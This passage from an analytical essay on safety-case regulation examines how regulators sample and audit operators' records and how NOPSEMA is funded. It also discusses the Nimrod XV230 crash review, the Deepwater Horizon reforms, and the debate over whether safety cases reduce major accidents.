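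The last row of the table applies to the 99% claims in the safety cases. No inspector can witness 299 tests on a visit, but the operator's records can hold that many. HSE recommended testing fire dampers weekly, which would give a platform with six dampers 312 results a year. The inspector's own few tests mainly help her decide whether to believe those records. If the records show a year of perfect closures but two of the six dampers stick when she tests them, she has reason to doubt the records as well as the dampers.

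This calculation is valid only if every valve is equally likely to be selected. Suppose all four defective valves are among ten that are hard to reach, and the operator offers the inspector only the other thirty. She could test all thirty and find no defects. HSE noted that some intake dampers sit low on the structure and may need scaffolding to reach, and it told operators to include them in their test programmes. An inspector who tests only the dampers that are easy to reach will probably miss the most corroded ones.

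The inspector must choose the valves herself, but she may have good reasons not to choose them all at random. If she goes straight to the oldest valves, or to those with overdue repairs, she will usually find more faults per day, but she can't then use her failure rate to estimate the state of all the valves. A sensible plan is to draw some at random, choose others that she suspects are faulty, and keep the two sets of results apart.

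HSE's onshore inspectors tell operators beforehand what they plan to inspect and when, so that the right people and documents are ready. But an operator could use the notice to overhaul the equipment due for inspection. One compromise is to announce the visit and the topic but draw the sample of valves on arrival.

### Hopkins and Wilkinson's model regulator

Australia designed a new offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA), around this kind of auditing. Peter Wilkinson led the team that set up NOPSA, which took over most of the offshore safety case regime on 1 January 2005. Later that year, *A Model for Best Practice Safety Regulation in the Mining Industry* (Hopkins and Wilkinson, 2005) drew on NOPSA for a regulatory design that other Australian governments could use for mines.

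The model question for an inspector on site to ask about a deluge system, which sprays water on a fire, is "Can you demonstrate it in operation for me, please?" Isolation tags warn people not to switch on equipment under maintenance. If an inspector notices that one is missing, she should find out why it was missing, why nobody had replaced it, and what that reveals about the isolation procedure, rather than just ask for a new one. Some of her visits should be unannounced.

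Cullen wanted the regulator to use the companies' own audits. Hopkins and Wilkinson agree that "auditing the auditors" could save time, but they report that even in mature regimes few companies have internal audits good enough to rely on, so the regulator must also do its own. They also oppose having consultants assess safety cases, because the regulator's staff would not build up the expertise they need for later audits, and because there are so few specialists that the consultant may have helped to write the case.

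Some of the regulator's staff need first-hand experience of the industry. Hopkins and Wilkinson propose recruiting by open advertisement, from outside government if necessary, and paying salaries that compete with the companies'. They want a separate authority partly because, if a government department paid market rates to a few inspectors, colleagues on ordinary salaries would resent it. They also suggest reasonable working hours, and long-service leave that staff receive only if they stay the full period.

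An inspector hired from an oil company may sympathise with former colleagues or hope to go back. Good pay and secure careers reduce that risk but don't remove it. Hopkins and Wilkinson also want each inspector to deal with many companies, mainly so that she can judge what standard is achievable. This variety also keeps any single operator's habits from coming to seem normal.

They would work out the number of staff from the visits needed rather than from past budgets, starting with two visits a year for the smallest mines and six for the largest. A hypothetical industry with 40 small sites and ten large ones would need 140 visits a year. If each visit took two inspectors four days on site and four days of preparation and reporting, the total would be 2,240 inspector-days, or about eleven full-time inspectors. Assessing safety cases and investigating accidents would require additional staff.

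Victoria's regulator for onshore sites had one safety case officer for every eight facilities, which Cooke and Sheers considered well resourced. It still had to compete for experts with the industry and with regulators in other states. They thought the shortage of experts would have been crippling if every state had started at the same time. To keep assessments independent, the regulator barred officers who had worked with a company on its safety case from assessing it.

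### Who pays for the inspectors

Hopkins and Wilkinson favour an annual levy on the industry, which covered all of NOPSA's costs. Treasuries often cut agencies that depend on the government's budget, and inspectors in other fields can fairly ask why offshore inspectors paid from the same budget should earn more. Operators also benefit from effective inspection because accidents are expensive. Esso spent hundreds of millions of dollars getting its Longford gas plant running again after an explosion there killed two workers in 1998.

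A regulator may go easy on the companies that pay for it. Hopkins and Wilkinson think the danger is greatest when a company pays a fee for each service, because companies will then press for the right to use a cheaper provider. NOPSA therefore charged one levy for routine work, including inspections, and billed actual costs only for investigating major incidents. An operator could not take its safety case elsewhere, an important difference from Britain's private verifiers, whom the operator chooses as well as pays.

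The authority took on environmental regulation in 2012 and is now the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). An explanatory document on the Federal Register of Legislation (2022) describes how its levies are set. NOPSEMA publishes a statement of its costs, the finance department assesses the associated risks, and a minister approves the result. Companies can therefore lobby the minister for lower levies, but they cannot refuse to pay a particular inspector.

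NOPSEMA's recent funding difficulties began when companies submitted fewer environment plans, for which they pay a levy on submission. NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* attributes the fall to legal uncertainty. NOPSEMA forecast a long-term shortfall, and the government gave it A$20 million. Levies also rose by 13% in July 2024. NOPSEMA spent cautiously and delayed hiring because of the forecast, which left staff costs A$3.3 million, or 7%, below budget. Income then recovered sooner than expected. Levies brought in A$61.9 million against a budget of A$37 million, and NOPSEMA ended the year with a surplus of A$33.9 million.

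Safety case levies should be steadier, since the operator pays every year that its case is in force. But they begin only once the case is accepted, which in principle gives the regulator a financial reason to accept it. The incentive is small for any one platform. The largest listed charge, for a fixed facility's safety management system, is A$255,700 a year, about half of one percent of NOPSEMA's spending. An industry-wide downturn is a bigger threat. KP3 showed that companies neglect maintenance when oil prices are low, so a levy that depends on their activity may shrink when there are the most problems for inspectors to find.

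NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, continues to recruit people with experience of the industry. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records 151 inspections that year, which led to 523 recommendations. Safety inspectors issued nine improvement notices and one prohibition notice, and NOPSEMA twice required an operator to revise its safety case.

More recent figures from NOPSEMA (2026) are less reassuring. Its inspectors carried out nine health and safety inspections in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23 in the same quarter of 2025. That quarter may be an exception, but a shortage of money is unlikely to have caused the drop.

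## The Nimrod crash and a safety case nobody challenged

Offshore operators have to send their safety cases to an external regulator. Britain's Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, but Hopkins points out that nobody sent the Nimrod's to an external regulator. The Nimrod MR2 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

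The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

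Nimrod crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air sent from another engine through the crossfeed duct. According to SPE, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay by the No. 7 fuel tank. Engineers called this a dry bay because it was not supposed to contain fuel.

The danger built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the crossfeed duct in about 1969. The company's successor, British Aerospace, added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run into the bay and touched a hot duct. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source.

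The presence of enemy forces cut short the investigation at the crash site. Investigators still obtained photographs and crucial recording equipment, but most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. However, British and American air accident investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry. The safety case should have covered both an overflow and a leak, so the doubt about where the fuel came from matters little for judging it.

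### Hazard H73

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE listed the fire risk from the hot ducts as hazard H73.

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73 was in both groups, so the percentages cannot be added together. Many of the open entries contained little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

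The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself. Grades combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so a team can call even a catastrophic fire acceptable if it thinks the fire is unlikely enough. The team classified H73 as "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he admitted a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

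A competent reader could have tested that grade with a few simple questions.

| Question about H73 | What the reader could have found |
|---|---|
| How could fuel get into the bay? | From fuel couplings and pipes, or from an overflow during refuelling |
| What could ignite it? | Ducts at about 400 degrees |
| What is the evidence that a leak is improbable? | Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s |
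| Has a hot duct ever failed? | One ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 |
| What would put out a fire? | Nothing: the bay had no fire suppression system and the crew could not reach it |

The last answer is the most alarming because the crew's survival depended on the fire never starting. A bowtie diagram of this fire would have had almost no controls on the right-hand side, which shows the measures that limit harm once a fire has started. The team needed very good evidence to call the fire "improbable", but the leaks and the ruptured duct were evidence against that.

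A reader could have discovered that BAE's work was unfinished without starting from H73. With 40% of the hazard entries in BAE's reports still open, someone who read five at random had about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of seeing no open entries. For ten entries, the chance was 0.6%. This check could have been done in an afternoon by someone who knew nothing about fuel systems.

### Three organisations and a PowerPoint session

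BAE knew the design best but had the weakest reason to look for flaws, because its predecessors had introduced them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that BAE had charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work. Staff rushed it and made many errors. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

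The project team was BAE's customer and should have caught this, but it had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team was part of a logistics organisation under orders to cut its costs by 20% in five years, so a finding that the fleet needed expensive changes would have been unwelcome. However, Haddon-Cave described the team as sloppy and complacent rather than hiding a danger it knew about.

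The third organisation was QinetiQ, a defence technology company that the ministry had created from part of its own research agency. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser to the project team. It had no obligation to BAE, but its customer, the project team, wanted the safety case finished. An assessor paid by the AI developer it assesses has a similar but stronger conflict of interest. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", though he did not show that being paid by the project team caused this.

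A simpler failure, the lack of proper independent checking, may explain more. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, where he asked no searching questions, and the company later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. Neither QinetiQ nor the project team had clarified the adviser's role. The team's own safety plan required it to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, but it had not done so properly.

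According to Haddon-Cave, the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. This format made BAE's omissions easier to miss, because an audience sees only the slides the presenter has chosen and can't turn to an entry the presenter would rather skip, as a reader with the hazard list could. Each organisation could also assume that another had checked the details. The team could rely on its adviser, the adviser on the customer responsible for the decision, and BAE on the two signatures.

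The people who serviced and flew the aircraft might have warned of the danger, but nobody had involved them in the safety case. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew it existed.

### Why thirty years of flying proved so little

Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had fatally undermined the safety case and turned it into a paperwork exercise.

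A long record without a catastrophic fire is evidence an engineer should consider, but it only supports a claim about the conditions in which the aircraft flew. For roughly its first twenty years in service, the Nimrod lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that was the most likely source of the fuel that caught fire. The RAF began to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq. Meanwhile the aircraft were getting older, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement. By 2004 the thirty-year record therefore described a younger aircraft that did less refuelling in the air.

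The fuel leaks should also have counted against the record. Haddon-Cave applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to them, meaning that people had come to accept the leaks as normal because they had not yet caused a disaster. Each leak that did not catch fire made the next one look less serious, even though every leak showed that fuel could escape.

### The Military Aviation Authority

By the day of publication, the Ministry of Defence had appointed an air marshal to the new post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer. Haddon-Cave went further and recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010.

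He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. They would be short and easy to understand, and front-line crews would help write them. The regulator would own each case and write it with the armed services, rather than pay industry to do so. That would have dealt with the outsourcing, but the regulator would then have had to challenge its own work.

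The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) did not adopt this arrangement. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* kept the old name and made the people accountable for the risk to life responsible for the case. This is closer to Cullen's offshore model and leaves the regulator free to criticise the case. Aircraft that the MAA regulates must also be on the military register, so the MAA can intervene at registration.

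The MAA is independent of each project team and squadron, but it is part of the ministry that buys and flies the aircraft. Its powers come from a charter issued by the defence secretary. A minister who disliked the MAA's decisions could presumably rewrite that charter more easily than Parliament could amend a law.

In the manual, the MAA says its audits found safety cases poorly defined and understood, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. Too often, they contained evidence but no argument connecting it. The MAA hired Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and universities, to study the problem. In 2016, Niteworks recommended that the MAA endorse safety cases at key stages of a programme and before registration, and the MAA accepted this.

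A regulator that publishes such findings about its own ministry has some freedom to speak. The findings also mean that, years after the Nimrod review, the ministry was still producing the kind of safety case that Haddon-Cave had criticised. When the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) published *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* in 2014, it had certified eight air systems, but that number cannot show whether the MAA was independent. A stronger test would be how often it had delayed or refused approval for an aircraft that commanders urgently wanted.

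Haddon-Cave's position shows that formal arrangements do not settle whether an inquiry is independent. Hugh Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*, his essay on the review, that the inquiry had no statutory powers, worked on ministry premises and used some seconded ministry staff. He still found its independence beyond doubt because of its conclusions and its readiness to name individuals. But Haddon-Cave had a legal career outside the ministry and only one report to write, whereas the MAA's staff have to work with the ministry every year.

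### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble is partly the form of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

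Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, described this as a loop in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. You believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world accordingly, and then believe it more strongly. The Nimrod team believed that the aircraft was safe, so it treated a fire as improbable, and the completed safety case then gave everyone another reason to believe it was safe.

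Leveson thinks the bias affects the regulator too. In another thread on the list, *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised her argument that a regulator who reads a case for safety may adopt the mindset of its writers instead of acting as their adversary. She proposes looking for ways the system is unsafe instead. For the Nimrod, an analyst would start with a fire in the dry bay and work backwards through everything that could bring fuel and heat together. The analyst would then look for a refuelling overflow, which a writer who begins with "the aircraft is safe" may never think of.

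*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave warned that diagrams with a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top and supporting claims below it could become self-fulfilling. Some he had seen were yards long. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York University told his review that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where they are not.

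### Can an independent reader correct the bias?

Wilkinson responded to Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, in a review that borrows its title. He accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thinks she gives this challenge too little attention and relies too much on the Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model of a safety case regime. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

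Wilkinson's answer works well for what actually happened with the Nimrod. BAE had listed the hazard but left it open, so the project team needed only someone who would read the reports and had the authority to reject them. HSE's assessors, who raised 588 serious concerns about the first offshore cases, would almost certainly have noticed that 40% of the list was unfinished.

Being independent of BAE makes it easier for a reader to object to a safety case, but the reader still has to think of the objection. Independent review would have worked less well if BAE had closed hazard H73 with a confident paragraph citing thirty years without a fire. A reader who began with that paragraph might have found it persuasive, especially after reading dozens of sound ones. If BAE had left the hazard out altogether, the documents would have given the reader nothing to question.

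Some evidence from railway inspection suggests that outsiders can make this mistake. Haddon-Cave quotes a former inspector of railways, Major Holden, who told Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Holden suggested that they might lack skill, or might believe their job was only to check compliance with an accepted case.

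Ladkin was less worried about confirmation bias. He asked on the mailing list why, if it was such a big problem, it did not cripple civil aviation. Engineers there approve designs on the American regulator's behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturer. His challenge was fair in 2014, but the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes since then have weakened it.

A reviewer can combine Wilkinson's remedy with Leveson's. Before opening the safety case, she could list the ways the aircraft might catch fire, look inside the bays, and ask the ground crew where they find fuel. Then she could compare her list with the operator's. Any hazard that appears only on hers is a finding, and making her list first protects her against adopting the writers' view. This takes more time and knowledge than commenting on a document, so a regulator would probably have to reserve it for the worst accidents. It also doesn't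 correct the writers' own bias, which matters if Wilkinson is right that most of the value of a safety case comes from preparing it. The operator would also have to set out to find dangers when preparing the case.

Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, also of York University, take a position between the two. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they call confirmation bias a credible criticism but reject others as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. They also admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, even though their university developed much of the method. They think researchers should compare safety cases with rival approaches to find out when each works best.

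A scheme in a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard calls for more argument, more evidence and greater independence when a problem or solution is more novel. This makes sense for a new kind of aircraft, but the Nimrod shows how it could mislead. Everyone thought they knew the aircraft, so they did not look at it closely.

Habli and colleagues give the example that research might show a theory about safety cases holds only when the writers expect a regulator to review their work rigorously. That is very close to Wilkinson's claim, and researchers could study it by comparing projects with strict and lenient reviewers. To study Leveson's claim, they could instead plant several hazards in a design, give one group of reviewers a finished safety case for it, ask another group to search the design from scratch, and count the hazards each group finds. This would cost far less than running a whole engineering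 project twice, which Habli and colleagues think no senior manager would approve.

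## Deepwater Horizon and the American debate on safety cases

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. BP had designed the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. Britain had required offshore safety cases since the 1990s, but the United States had not. The American regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department.

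President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, led by former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. In January 2011 the commission blamed the blowout on systematic failures of risk management at the three companies. It also found that MMS had lacked adequate independence, expertise and money for years.

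### What was wrong with MMS

MMS leased the seabed, collected the revenue, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. A 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while also protecting people and the environment. The commission found that politicians who wanted revenue and companies that wanted faster permits had often pushed MMS towards development. *Blame to go around*, in Safety+Health, quotes the commission as saying that MMS had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling from its creation. Federal oil and gas leases brought in about $13 billion a year, according to Petroleum News. Britain had moved responsibility for safety out of its energy department twenty years earlier because of the same conflict.

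MMS also had very few inspectors. According to a 2010 Interior Department review reported by the Society of Environmental Journalists, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or about one inspector for every 55 facilities. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 platforms. Offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982, while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third. The work had also become harder, because the number of producing Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

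Reilly told a hearing that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray* says the department's inspector general found inspectors overwhelmed and insufficiently trained. They had no official procedures for some of their most important decisions, and their supervisors did not always back them against the industry. Oil companies could pay engineers far more than MMS could. The commission wanted the new safety agency to use pay scales like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

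MMS inspectors worked through a checklist of possible violations. They could confirm that a listed valve was present and tested, but not that BP had a sound plan for sealing a particular well. The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk at Macondo. At least seven of them saved time, and all nine had a less risky alternative. For example, BP did not wait for more centralizers, which hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Later, a pressure test gave troubling results that nobody could explain, and the crew carried on without further checks. An inspector would have had to be on the rig that day to catch that.

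One of the nine decisions did come before the regulator, when MMS approved BP's proposal to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the seabed. MMS needed a desk reviewer who knew enough about wells to question the plan, and more frequent visits to the rig would not have met that need.

MMS had tried to get better information. Under several administrations, it proposed requiring companies to manage their own and their contractors' hazards under a documented Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), but the industry opposed this. It also proposed collecting more data on incidents, but dropped the idea after the White House budget office agreed with companies' objections to the cost. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas.

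Randall Luthi, who ran MMS from 2007 to 2009, disputed that the whole industry had a problem. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel*, he pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without another accident like Macondo. That is a better record than the Nimrod's thirty years, but it doesn't rule out a serious risk. If each deepwater well had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending like Macondo, there would be about a 25% chance of drilling 14,000 without a disaster. The commission counted 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which Gulf crews lost control of a well.

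### The break-up

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that MMS be divided on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. Revenue collection went to a separate office under the plan in the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The rest of MMS was renamed, then split in 2011 into one bureau for leasing and another for safety, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Salazar also promised $29 million for more inspectors, better training and stronger enforcement.

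The commission thought this was a real improvement but did not go far enough, because the department would still feel pressure to increase production. It wanted an independent safety agency within the department, led by a director with an engineering or technical background whom the Senate would confirm for a term of five or six years. Industry fees would fund the agency. At the time, inspection fees raised about $10 million a year, or 3% of the regulator's budget. BSEE's director was instead chosen by the interior secretary and had no fixed term.

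Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* gives a reason to doubt that reorganisation alone could protect the regulator. For years before the spill, politicians and the public had increasingly favoured production over caution. The spill interrupted this trend only briefly, and attention had returned to encouraging exploration before the well was capped. Those politicians still controlled BSEE's budget. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that key challenges remained after the reorganisation.

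The regulator finally adopted the SEMS rule in September 2010. A revised version took effect in June 2013 and required operators to consult their employees and hire accredited outside firms to audit their systems. The commission had recommended outside audits every three to five years, but it also wanted the government's own expert teams to inspect every operation, sometimes without notice.

### The case for adopting the British model

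The commission recommended keeping prescriptive rules and adding safety cases, starting in water more than 5,000 feet deep, in complex geology and in frontier areas such as the Arctic. The technology there was changing faster than a regulator could write rules, and each well had its own dangers. Contractors also did many of the important jobs, and MMS had never held them directly accountable. A safety case would require the operator and the rig owner to assess the risks of one specific operation and bring every contractor into a single plan.

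Under a safety case regime, the operator at Macondo would have had to name the pressure test as a control and state beforehand what result counted as a pass. The crew could still have misread the gauges, but they and anyone on shore who asked about the test would have had a performance standard to compare the readings with.

According to Hopkins, the United States had two of his five elements, a hazard-management framework and workforce involvement, although the second was still developing offshore. The other three were missing. The regulator did not accept or reject an operator's hazard plan before work began, and the country lacked both a sufficiently competent and independent regulator and a working general duty to reduce risk. American offshore law tells leaseholders to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, but Hopkins calls this duty a dead letter because nobody suggested prosecuting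 BP under it after Macondo.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2010 that would have required a safety case with each new application for a drilling lease, but it did not become law.

### Should the government do the auditing?

In 2012 remarks quoted by Hopkins, BSEE director James Watson said his agency would itself do "very few audits" of the new management systems. He feared that companies would otherwise rely on the government to find their problems.

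A manager who expects a federal audit may spend her time preparing for the auditor, then treat a clean report as proof that the rig is safe. On the Nimrod project, each organisation could assume that another had done the checking.

A regulator can review some of the companies' audits and carry out others, as Cullen proposed, without managing the companies. Hopkins replies in a later paper that many operators around the world manage hazards properly only when a competent regulator is checking. If BSEE left nearly all the audits to firms that the operators paid, it had few ways to tell which operators those were. A modest sample of its own audits would have let it compare its findings with those of the firms. *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes the SEMS regime as meant to mimic many principles of the North Sea's safety cases, but Watson proposed to leave out the challenge from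 a regulator.

### Steinzor's objection

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011) that safety cases were the wrong choice for America. Her main worry was that safety cases would be kept secret and overseen by a weak regulator. In Britain, only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could see a whole safety case, so if the regulator lacked the staff to challenge it, nobody else could. She wanted compliance documents open to inspectors general, Congress's auditors, campaign groups, insurers and investors, who could then hold the companies to account.

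The objection about secrecy is hard to answer. Very few people at the Nimrod aircraft's home base, for example, knew that its safety case existed. But secrecy is not one of Hopkins's five elements, and a government could publish most of each case and withhold only the commercial and security details. Outside readers would still need expertise, though an insurer or a retired drilling engineer may have plenty.

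On staffing, Steinzor wrote that even a minimal safety case regime would need inspectors in numbers greater "by orders of magnitude". The answer depends on the model:

| Staffing ratio | Staff needed for 3,500 Gulf facilities | Multiple of the 55 inspectors in post |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria's onshore regulator: one officer for eight sites | About 440 | 8 |
| HSE's offshore division in its early years: about one inspector for two installations | About 1,750 | 32 |

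These comparisons are rough because many of the Gulf's platforms are small and stand in shallow water. The commission's plan to begin with the most dangerous wells would also have needed far fewer people. Even so, the regulator would have had to hire many experts from an industry that paid them better, and Steinzor was right to doubt that Congress would fund the hiring.

Steinzor also thought the British system tolerated too much risk. HSE's guidance limited a worker's chance of dying in a year to 1 in 1,000, which on a platform with 200 workers would mean one death every five years on average. That limit is a ceiling, however, and the ALARP duty to reduce risk still applies below it. She says in her summary that operators need spend no more than $1.5 million per life saved, but the guidance she describes in the body of the paper multiplies the value of a life by six, which gives about $9.5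 million.

BP had long experience with British safety cases, and its London headquarters kept tight control of its operations elsewhere. Her most awkward question for supporters was why, if writing safety cases creates a safety culture, BP did not take that culture to the Gulf. BP's failure to do so is good evidence that the document does not change a company by itself. The regulator may explain the difference, as Wilkinson would expect, because BP faced a competent one in the North Sea but not in the Gulf.

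Steinzor preferred to mandate the best available "failsafe" technology, train workers to use it, and impose strong civil and criminal liability. The Center for Progressive Reform, the campaign group she led, complained in *Deepwater Horizon spill commission waivers on self regulation* that safety cases come down to management discretion at each facility. Hopkins replies that an operator has to specify its technical standards, which the regulator can then enforce. Wilkinson, in his reply to Leveson, adds that detailed rules suit the American nuclear submarine fleet, which has a few classes of boat and one owner, much better than offshore installations that differ in design, equipment and ownership. The blowout preventer on the seabed at Macondo was meant as the last defence against a blowout but did not stop this one, so somebody still has to check whether a failsafe will work in the accident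 it is meant for.

### The Richmond refinery fire

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue rules, took up the same argument onshore. In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. All nineteen workers caught in the vapour cloud escaped, but about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment after the fire.

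The CSB found that California's workplace safety agency had carried out three planned inspections of the refinery since 2006, which took 150 inspector-hours in total and led to no fines. Under a national programme, federal inspectors in other states had spent about 1,000 hours on each refinery. Finding a pipe that is corroding from the inside takes time, because an inspector has to look through years of thickness readings and ask why the company did not act on its own specialists' advice.

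In a draft report in December 2013, the CSB urged California to introduce safety cases for refineries. Two of the board's three members voted the next month to delay the report for further work. California used fees from refineries to pay for more inspectors, and new refinery rules took effect in October 2017. Refineries now have to study how their equipment corrodes and degrades, consider inherently safer designs, and let workers stop dangerous operations. The rules require much of the analysis that goes into a safety case, but refineries still do not need the state to accept a safety case before they operate.

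### Do safety cases prevent disasters?

The CSB asked Hopkins for a paper on whether such a regime could pass the government's economic tests. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) begins with how little can be quantified. The 2006 study for HSE compared major accidents at onshore sites before and after safety cases became compulsory. It found no direct evidence of a lower risk, but the accidents were too rare to show a trend.

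Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the consultancy DNV, gave Hopkins an offshore example. The North Sea had two disasters with great loss of life in eight years: the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland in Norway in 1980, which killed 123 people, and Piper Alpha. At that rate, there should have been about six more in the next 25 years, but there were none after Britain and Norway changed their regulatory regimes.

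This improvement could be luck. If the new regimes made no difference and the two disasters were equally likely to happen at any time in the 33 years, the chance that both would fall in the first eight is (8/33)², or about 6%. If the Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 with nobody on board also counts as a disaster, the chance that at least two of the three would fall in the first eight years is about 15%. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a disaster, and Pitblado himself warned that the numbers were too small to rely on.

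The European Commission claimed in 2011 that Britain's offshore regime had halved the risk of a major accident. Its evidence was that injuries and deaths had fallen by half. Hopkins rejects this inference because companies with very few injuries have gone on to have disasters.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, since a leak is often the first stage of a disaster. Hopkins notes that major and significant leaks in British waters fell by at least half after 1992, although the improvement stopped in about 2006. He also compares the United States with Norway, which has something close to a safety case regime. Between 2007 and 2009 Norway had lower rates of lost well control, fires, collisions and deaths. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes Reilly's figures of five deaths per 100 million hours worked in the United States, compared with one in the North Sea and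 the rest of Europe. Norway's reported injury rate was about twice the American rate, but the presidential commission thought American companies were probably failing to report many injuries.

None of this evidence separates the effect of the safety case from that of the regulator who reads it, because Norway and Britain differed from the United States in both, as well as in their unions, industries and laws. Much of the other evidence is opinion. A 2003 research review by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards, but mixed views on safety culture. HSE's later review of its offshore regulations took what it called a "light touch" approach, using surveys, workshops and in-house data. A safety case regime with a strong regulator probably reduces risk, but the evidence doesn't show by how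 much, and it offers little support for introducing safety cases without such a regulator.

### Why the cost-benefit test blocks reform

The White House requires American agencies to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its costs, in numbers where possible. To justify requiring safety cases, an agency would have to estimate how often disasters happen, what each one costs, and what share of them the requirement would prevent.

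Suppose that a blowout costing $40 billion, roughly what Hopkins gives for Macondo, happens once every 40 years. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. Safety cases that cost $300 million a year would pass a cost-benefit test if they prevented half of these blowouts, saving $500 million a year, but would fail if they prevented a tenth, saving $100 million. The fractions and the frequency are all guesses, so an opponent can always produce a calculation in which the rule fails.

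Some of the missing data might have come from the incident reports that MMS tried to collect before Macondo. The budget office objected to the cost of that proposal, which made it harder to show later that any other safety rule was worth its cost.

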